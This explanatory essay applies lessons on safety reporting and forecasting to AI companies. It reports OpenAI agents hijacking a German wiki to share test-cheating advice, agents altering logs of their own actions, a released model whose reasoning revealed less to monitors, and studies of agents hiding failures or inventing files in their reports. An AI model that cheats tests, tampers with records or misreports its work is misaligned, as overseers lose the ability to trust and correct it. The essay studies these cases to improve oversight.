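The signs in May and June seem not to have reached the right people, but two employees did warn executives. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries a New York Times report on e-mails they sent months before the breach. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

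The employees were warning about a limit in the data. If nobody is watching what agents do during a test, a lack of reported trouble means little. According to Forlini, OpenAI's technical report later showed that the company's monitoring had been inadequate and had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

The Times saw the messages, so the warning is well documented. The claim that OpenAI did nothing about it depends on the two employees' accounts. Reporters looked for such e-mails after the breach, and executives may have received many other warnings that led to action or were not borne out.

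OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took every security report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns and acted promptly on flaws that outside researchers reported. He also said that it needed to improve faster and had slowed some AI development. His reply appears in 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times story. Nothing he said contradicts the e-mails. Independent researchers, however, told the Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded the flaws they found.

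The two employees had already reached people with authority, who replied by pointing to the schedule, so a channel for raising concerns would not have solved the problem they described. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, the managers with authority to stop it did not hear that the engineers objected.

Other reports suggest that such doubts are common, but they can't show how common. In *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story republished by AsiaOne, five unnamed people said that staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources, who told her that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some feared that executives would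 put profit first.

One person's grudge can't explain a story with two dozen sources. But if only one in 100 people at a company of 5,000 held this view, that would still be 50 people who might talk to a reporter. Anonymity protects employees who would otherwise stay silent, but it also prevents readers from judging whether a source attended the meetings or heard about them later.

Both companies answered Mills on the record. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and mentioned that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

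### Incidents that outsiders heard about months later

On 4 September 2026 Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site about programming, for about two months to exchange advice on cheating in tests. They had made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared.

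According to Nolan, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* quotes the company's answer: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The company firmly denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation, but the public statements do not settle whether executives discouraged employees from talking about the incident.

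The wiki itself provides better evidence about when OpenAI knew. Nightingale, the group of researchers who found the edits, reported that the agents stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the site. The group inferred that employees had noticed the activity and shut it down. This inference doesn't depend on anyone's memory or motives, but it is circumstantial and cannot show how far up the company the news went.

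In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) noted that the researchers' findings suggested OpenAI had known about the breaches by June, and asked when it had found out. He also asked when the company had told its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board. The letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If that is right, staff may have come to see such incidents as routine, as shuttle engineers did with damaged O-rings.

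A later Reuters story, carried by Euronext, quoted Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who had counted 18 sites besides the wiki that the agents used between May and July. Nobody had disclosed those 18 sites.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach one day after finding evidence that its agents were responsible. If Nightingale's inference is right, the wiki incident stayed private for more than two months. This difference fits the models of disclosure. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so silence would have been risky. Hardly anyone was looking at an old programming wiki, so silence there revealed nothing. But the Hugging Face breach was also far more serious, and a company might reasonably disclose serious incidents first. These two cases are not enough to show which explanation is right.

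A direct question should make it harder to stay silent, because the person asking then knows there may be something to tell. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan reports that, according to Ryan, the company refused to answer. A refusal like that invites suspicion, but it did OpenAI little harm until researchers found the wiki on their own.

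### Duties to report in Europe and the United States

OpenAI argued that the wiki incident was an example of misalignment, meaning an AI system had not followed human intentions, and that it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. It said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and that the company was writing its own framework.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act may apply here. It requires companies to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office if their general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Nolan gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents, but these come from a code of practice that helps companies comply. The article itself only requires reports "without undue delay". On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.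 If OpenAI learned of the incident in June and the 15-day deadline applied, the report was due by mid-July.

The deadline may not have applied, because the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. Thousands of edits to a neglected website might not qualify. The Act also requires companies to inform the regulator, not the public, so a company could comply fully without anyone else finding out.

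In the United States no law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told her that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. He wants legislators to extend them, because a company can abandon a voluntary framework. (Laws that protect employees who speak out are a separate matter.)

### Decisions to hold back

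Bad news sometimes changes decisions. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some work on its models and delayed its next one, GPT-6 Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices, according to Axios. By the end of September, it had announced that it would not release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and had paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

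The delay to GPT-6 Astra shows that safety concerns can postpone a release. But the delay came after a public breach, when members of Congress and state attorneys general were asking questions, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without outside scrutiny.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, although its evaluations had found that the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehaviour, revealed substantially less than before. The company published this finding but did not treat it as a reason to wait any longer.

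OpenAI's systems have had more reported incidents than those of its rivals. According to 杨, The New York Times described more than ten incidents in which the systems acted without instructions, for example by trying to break into US government websites or inventing data.

The count is a poor measure of how OpenAI compares with its rivals. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. A company that looks harder for such cases, or publishes more of them, will appear to have worse models. Similarly, the hospital units with the most open staff in Edmondson's study had the highest recorded error rates. If readers hold a high count against a company, its rivals will have a reason to publish fewer cases.

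### When a company cannot rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. These protected the model against theft and limited its answers on a narrow set of subjects related to weapons of mass destruction. In a notice titled *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections*, Anthropic explained that it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

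Under Anthropic's policy, "we cannot rule it out" was enough to require the safeguards, though it usually sounds weak coming from an engineer, because the burden of proof lay with those who thought the safeguards unnecessary. NASA had put that burden on Thiokol's engineers and treated their "inconclusive" evidence as permission to launch.

Here is an invented example of where the choice of burden of proof matters. Suppose a company adds costly safeguards to any system that fails more than once in 1,000 uses.

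| Test result | Failure rates compatible with the result (95% confidence) | Safeguards if tests must show danger | Safeguards unless tests rule danger out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 runs, no failures | Up to 9.5% | No | Yes |
| 300 runs, no failures | Up to 1% | No | Yes |
| 3,000 runs, no failures | Up to 0.1% | No | No |
| 3,000 runs, 12 failures | 0.2% to 0.7% | Yes | Yes |

The two policies differ only when the tests are too small to answer the question. If the company adds safeguards until tests rule the danger out, the team has a reason to run more tests. The release manager could then report the 1% upper bound from her 300 clean runs and have it lead directly to a decision.

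Shifting the burden of proof also gives product teams a reason to overstate their results. If a team can avoid expensive safeguards only by showing that the failure rate is below 0.1%, it gains by claiming more precision than its tests support, so someone who understands testing still has to check the claim.

Anthropic still released Claude Opus 4, but its doubts led it to take precautions, as TEPCO's doubts could have led it to install watertight doors. The notice is Anthropic's own account, and a company that sells itself partly on safety has an incentive to publicise its caution. But the notice also publicly commits the company to a reason for its precautions, which outsiders can cite when the next doubtful result arrives.

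OpenAI's policy was different for models that reached its highest risk level, "critical". The company had pledged to pause development of such models until it had better controls, Fortune (2026) reported after the Hugging Face breach. For cyberattacks, that level included models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by themselves. Several safety experts told Fortune that the breach appeared to show that OpenAI's models had reached it. If a company pauses only once it accepts that a model has reached the critical level, it can keep developing the model while people argue about whether it has.

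### When AI agents write the reports

Companies now give work to AI agents and read the agents' own reports of the results. Developers train models to produce answers that people or automated graders will rate highly, and some grading rules give a confident guess more credit than an admission of ignorance. An agent's reports can therefore look much like those of a subordinate who is reluctant to admit failure, though the agent has no career to protect.

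In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 agents 200 ordinary tasks with obstacles built in. For example, they asked an agent to answer a question from a file, but disabled the tool that opened the file. An honest agent would report the problem. They counted a case as "upward deception" when the agent's final report described a success but the record of its actions showed a failure, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

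| Obstacle | Average share of reports that hid it | Range across the 11 agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76% | 55–90% |
| The agent could not open the file, but a similar one was nearby | 54% | 3–90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72% | 30–98% |
| The file did not exist | 61% | 0–83% |

In the third kind of task, Guo and colleagues counted only reports in which the agent used the similar file without saying so. In the last two kinds, agents invented the missing file in 22% of cases when they had no download tool and in 45% when the file did not exist.

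Guo and colleagues tested three agents with high rates of hidden failures by removing instructions to answer in a fixed format, such as choosing one of several options. The share of hidden failures fell by 23 to 40 percentage points. A fixed format may leave no obvious place to say that a file would not open, much as a slide with one box for the failure rate leaves a manager nowhere to note her doubts.

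Telling the same three agents not to guess and to report any problems also made them hide fewer failures. The share of misleading reports fell from 64% to 25% for one agent, from 83% to 50% for another and from 78% to 30% for the third.

These percentages apply to tasks that Guo and colleagues had made impossible. If one ordinary task in 50 met such an obstacle and 65% of the reports on those tasks hid it, about 13 reports in 1,000 would wrongly describe a success. A manager who reads hundreds of reports a week would see several false ones without knowing which. GPT-5, one of the 11 models tested, also judged the answers, so some judgements may be wrong. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones. GPT-5 hid no failures when the file did not exist, but it hid 73% of them when it had no download tool.

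AI traders rarely made false reports in a simulated company described in *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026). An older open model, Llama 3.3, played a founder, a manager and two traders. The traders took positions in a market and told the manager what they held. In one version, a fixed rule set the traders' budgets according to what they had actually done, so lying gained them nothing. In the other, the manager divided the money using the traders' reports, so a lie might have won them a larger budget. Traders misreported their positions in 23 of 1,200 decisions in the first version and 4 of 1,200 in the second.

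More often, a trader had market information that would have helped the firm and did not share it with the other trader. When the founder put pressure on the firm, the rate of withholding rose from 1.7% to 6.1% in the version with fixed rules. In the version where the manager divided the money, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

When the founder attached consequences to poor results, the manager treated the two traders more unequally. Out of a pot of 2.0, the average gap between them rose from 0.55 to 0.85, roughly a change from a 64–36 split to a 71–29 split. Yet only 0.3% of the manager's messages contained an explicit threat to take money away, so someone who read its written reviews for signs of pressure would have missed much of the effect. Zhang and colleagues caution that they used one model, and that the difference becomes doubtful if they leave out the pressure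 level with the largest gap.

The contrast with Guo and colleagues' results may come from the tasks. A trader reporting its position has a true answer to give, but when an agent cannot open a file, its only honest answer is to admit failure, which the agents tended not to do.

A manager can check an AI agent more easily than a human subordinate in one respect, because software can record everything the agent does. Guo and colleagues found records in which an agent noted that it could find no dose for a medicine, then gave a specific dose in its answer. These checks depend on accurate records. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident put considerable effort into altering the logs of their own actions to make their test answers look legitimate.

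## Trials of remedies

Trying a remedy also tests the explanation behind it. If people exaggerate because accuracy earns them nothing, paying them for accuracy should change their reports. If they keep quiet because they fear punishment, protecting them should bring out more bad news. The test is imperfect, because a remedy can work for a reason its designers did not expect, and organisations seldom change one thing at a time.

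### Paying for accuracy

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts that is still used for all kinds of forecasts. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability the forecaster stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the release manager believes there is a 70% chance that her system's failure rate after release will be below one in 1,000. Her average cost depends on what she says:

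Saying 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Saying 100%: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

More generally, if the true chance is p and she says q, her average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She cannot change the first part, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so she expects the lowest penalty when she reports the chance she believes. Understating her confidence adds as much to the penalty as overstating it by the same amount.

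Van Zant's experiment gives some support to this remedy, since his advisers became more modest under a scheme that paid best for honesty. But by then they also no longer had an audience, which may explain part of the change.

Scores separate honest forecasters from bluffers only after many outcomes. If a manager correctly gives ten events a 70% chance each and a colleague says 100% every time, the colleague still has the better total about 15% of the time. If the company gives a prize only to the best forecaster, ten people who all say 70% would tie, with a 10% chance each, so one of them could raise her chance to about 15% by bluffing. The company should pay for each person's score rather than for rank.

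Forecasts of rare disasters are harder to judge by scoring. Feynman reported that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers would have had the better Brier score for the 24 flights before Challenger. Even over the programme's 135 flights and two losses, the average scores are almost the same, at 0.0146 for the engineers and 0.0148 for the managers.

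A logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. It also rewards honesty, and it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. The engineers' total is about 10.5 and the managers' about 23. But the managers would again have had the better score until the first seven people died. A company that wants to score its safety forecasts has to choose events that happen often, such as minor failures or the results of the next round of tests.

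### Marking language models

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this teaches models to bluff. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave a little.

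Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs three points and "I don't know" costs nothing, a model that is right with probability c earns c − 3(1 − c) on average by answering. That is above zero only if c is more than 75%. For any other threshold t, the right penalty is t/(1 − t). (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

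In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. Applying different penalties to the same answers reverses the models' ranking.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
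| Points per 100 questions, 1-point penalty | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Points per 100 questions, 3-point penalty | −209.8 | −46.4 |

GPT-5-mini looked worse than o4-mini under ordinary marking because it left so many questions unanswered. When the instructions changed the incentive by stating that a blank would count as wrong, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% unanswered and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%.

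Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points out of 100, so a developer trying to top a ranking would leave it out. With the penalty for a wrong answer stated in the question, it raised every model's score. The models were still overconfident, and when the penalty was three or nine points, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

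Smaller models responded much less sensibly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. They should have declined more questions when the confidence required to answer rose from 50% to 90%, but without further instructions they declined slightly fewer. At the 75% threshold, adding a one-line instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, changing the threshold made almost no difference.

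The line gave the models an obvious way to answer "I don't know", much as removing a fixed answer format helped the agents that Guo and colleagues studied. It also led them to decline far too often. At the 50% threshold, one model declined 483 of 500 questions, although its best guesses on those were right 32% of the time. Moon warns that a high rate of "I don't know" does not show that a model is following the rule. Likewise, if every report in a company suddenly carries a caveat, that does not show that staff are reporting uncertainty accurately.

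Leaving the decision to software outside the model worked better. The software estimated how likely each answer was to be right, based on earlier answers that had been checked, and released only the answers that scored above the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, it released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. But when the checked answers came from a different set of questions, the method sometimes did worse than declining every question.

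### Whether test makers have changed their marking

The scoring of AI models has changed in part. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that takes away a point for a wrong answer and none for declining, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, now includes it in a widely followed index of model ability. In the version current in November 2026, the benchmark makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding false answers.

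Five of the index's other tests, which make up half of the total, mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. A model that admits it cannot do one of these tasks scores the same as one that gives a confident wrong answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly found that none of four dominant benchmarks gave credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues had argued that separate tests for false answers would not be enough while the main ones still rewarded guessing.

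### Reports that cannot be used against the sender

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and nearly hit the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines.

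The FAA responded by paying for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report a mistake or hazard. NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, describes it as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so it asked NASA, which cannot, to receive the reports and remove the names. The FAA also waives the penalty for many accidental violations if the person reports them within ten days.

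According to General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023), the system was on course for over 100,000 reports that year, 52% more than in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded many flights. People clearly will report their own mistakes on these terms. The volume does not show how much of this is due to confidentiality and how much to the waiver, since a pilot who fears a fine has a selfish reason to report. It also does not show how many accidents the reports prevented, because no comparable country's airlines were randomly assigned to go without such a system. The experiment by Baader and colleagues is better evidence on the cause because they varied anonymity themselves.

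A reporting channel also needs people to read the reports. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that its funding had not risen since 1997 while reports were reaching record numbers, and that about ten part-time experts reviewed them all. In 2023 the system was expected to send about 243 alerts to the people responsible for a hazard, or about one for every 400 reports. Many of the rest may still be useful to researchers, but reviewers have to pick out the urgent warnings from among them.

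Airlines also trained crews to speak up, in courses called crew resource management, which teach captains to invite challenges and junior officers to make them. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations and found that the training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. But O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), who studied American naval aviators, found a lack of evidence that it affected the accident rate between 1997 and 2007. Serious accidents are so rare that ten years of records might not show a real improvement. The behaviour results are therefore more informative, and they suggest that some silence comes from habit and rank, and that training can alter this without changing anyone's pay.

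### Laws for employees of AI companies

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects certain employees who warn of a "catastrophic risk". *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes this as a risk that endangers 50 lives or threatens $1 billion in damage.

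California already protected employees who reported that their employer was breaking the law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. SB 53 extends this protection to reports of dangers that may be legal. The main rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), is that employers may not stop an employee from telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to act, as long as the employee has "reasonable cause" to believe the information reveals such a danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, where a good-faith belief is enough.

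This is a lighter burden of proof than the one Boisjoly faced, since the employee need not show that a disaster will happen. But the anonymous channel is for a "specific and substantial danger", and an engineer who knows only that the tests are too weak to reveal a danger might not qualify. The release manager's worry about deleted files would almost certainly not count as a catastrophe.

Before the bill passed, legislators removed contractors from its whistleblower rules and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell employees their rights, but thought the protections fell short.

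There is no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would let employees take warnings about security flaws to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Those who suffered retaliation would get their jobs back with double back pay. Grassley's office argues that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI workers from coming forward. The bill had not moved beyond its first committee by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

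Such laws address the fear of dismissal. They would do little to help people who hide a mistake out of embarrassment, as many workers in Sloof and colleagues' experiments seem to have done. They also cannot make executives act on a warning, which was the problem for the two OpenAI employees who wrote about monitoring.

### Betting on the company's own projects

A prediction market lets a company collect opinions without asking anyone to speak at a meeting. The company might issue contracts that pay $1 if a product launches by June. If the price is 60 cents, traders as a group put the chance at about 60%. An engineer who thinks the chance is 30% can sell at 60 cents and expect to gain 30 cents per contract, so she has a reason to reveal her doubt and does not have to persuade her boss.

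Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third company. The markets beat the companies' expert forecasters, reducing the average squared error by as much as 25%. This makes the typical error about 13% smaller, a useful but modest gain. The markets did better even though they had few traders, small rewards and participants who might have wanted to push the price.

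The improvement suggests that employees knew things the official forecasts left out, but it does not show that anyone had suppressed them, because averaging many opinions removes some errors even when everyone is candid. An earlier study of Google, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that prices in the company's prediction markets were too optimistic, especially on days when Google's shares rose, and that new employees were among the optimists. These traders gained nothing by flattering a manager, so some of their optimism was probably sincere. People who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to trade alike, so a market of 100 people may hold far fewer than 100 independent opinions.

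Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the record of company prediction markets as mixed. A market needs a question that will have a clear answer by a known date, such as "Will the product launch by June?" A question like "Do our tests resemble real use?" would first have to be turned into a forecast about a later measurement.

### Correcting budgets from past projects

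Flyvbjerg and others recommend reference class forecasting, in which the planner finds a group of comparable projects, works out how far each overran, and adds enough to the new estimate to reduce the risk of an overrun to a level the organisation accepts. Rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data overran by 39% on average, so adding the average overrun to a line estimated at €1 billion would give a budget of €1.39 billion. The British Treasury has asked departments to make adjustments of this kind since 2003.

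The method would help equally whether planners were sincere optimists or liars, so it can be used without knowing why estimates were low, but its success would not reveal the reason. A planner who knows that the ministry will add 39% can cut his estimate by 28% and arrive at the old figure, and a contractor who learns of the larger budget may spend it. These responses make it hard to interpret a comparison of overruns before and after a ministry adopts the method. A fairer trial would randomly assign similar projects to corrected or ordinary budgets and track the final cost as well as the overrun, since a generous budget can eliminate overruns without saving money.

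Asking planners to think harder does not reliably improve their estimates. *Backward planning* reviews experiments that tried to improve people's estimates of how long a task would take by having them break it into parts. Some found an improvement and others found none, and making a detailed plan sometimes made people more optimistic.

### Before the discussion starts

If people drop their doubts because they hear others first, collecting opinions in writing before anyone speaks should preserve those doubts, as writing answers down did for many of Asch's students. In the Delphi method, experts write their forecasts separately, a coordinator circulates them without names, and everyone revises. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the method in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in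 two. This count doesn't show how much accuracy differed, and eight studies are not many.

A written vote could harden opinions before anyone has heard the evidence, so the chair of the release meeting might do better to ask each person to write down the most worrying fact they know. The engineer would then have to write about the size of the test folders, and everyone would read it before the product director spoke.

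The psychologist Gary Klein (2007) proposes in *Performing a Project Premortem* that a team imagine its project has already failed and that each member write down why. A person who names a likely cause then looks perceptive instead of disloyal.

Klein supports the premortem with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He says it showed that people who imagine an event has already happened are 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins notes in *The premortem* that the researchers never judged whether the reasons were good. He also describes a more direct test from 2010, in which Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 students assess a plan for dealing with a flu outbreak in one of five ways. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone.

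Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and there was no outcome to check the students' confidence against. They also had no boss in the room, so the result cannot confirm Klein's claim that the exercise makes it safe to object. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) noted that researchers had run few controlled, randomised experiments on any method of reviewing plans.

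### Too many warnings

A company that rewards warnings can get more of them than it can use. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 projects have a serious fault, and it can investigate only 100. With no reward, staff flag 80% of the faulty projects and 5% of the sound ones. With a bonus for any warning, they flag 95% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones.

| | Warnings | Correct warnings | Faults found by 100 investigations |
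|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 65 | 16 | 16 |
| Bonus for any warning | 313 | 19 | 6 |

With the bonus, the warnings include three more real faults, but the investigators, who choose at random which warnings to check, find ten fewer. Managers who see 94 false alarms in every 100 warnings may also stop paying attention, which would bring the company back to where it started.

Asking staff for a probability with each warning would help. Investigators could start with the warnings rated most likely to be right. An investigation shows within weeks whether a warning was right, so the company could apply the Brier score to the ratings without waiting for a disaster. It would also need to investigate a few low-rated warnings, chosen at random, or staff would never learn whether they had been right to rate them low.
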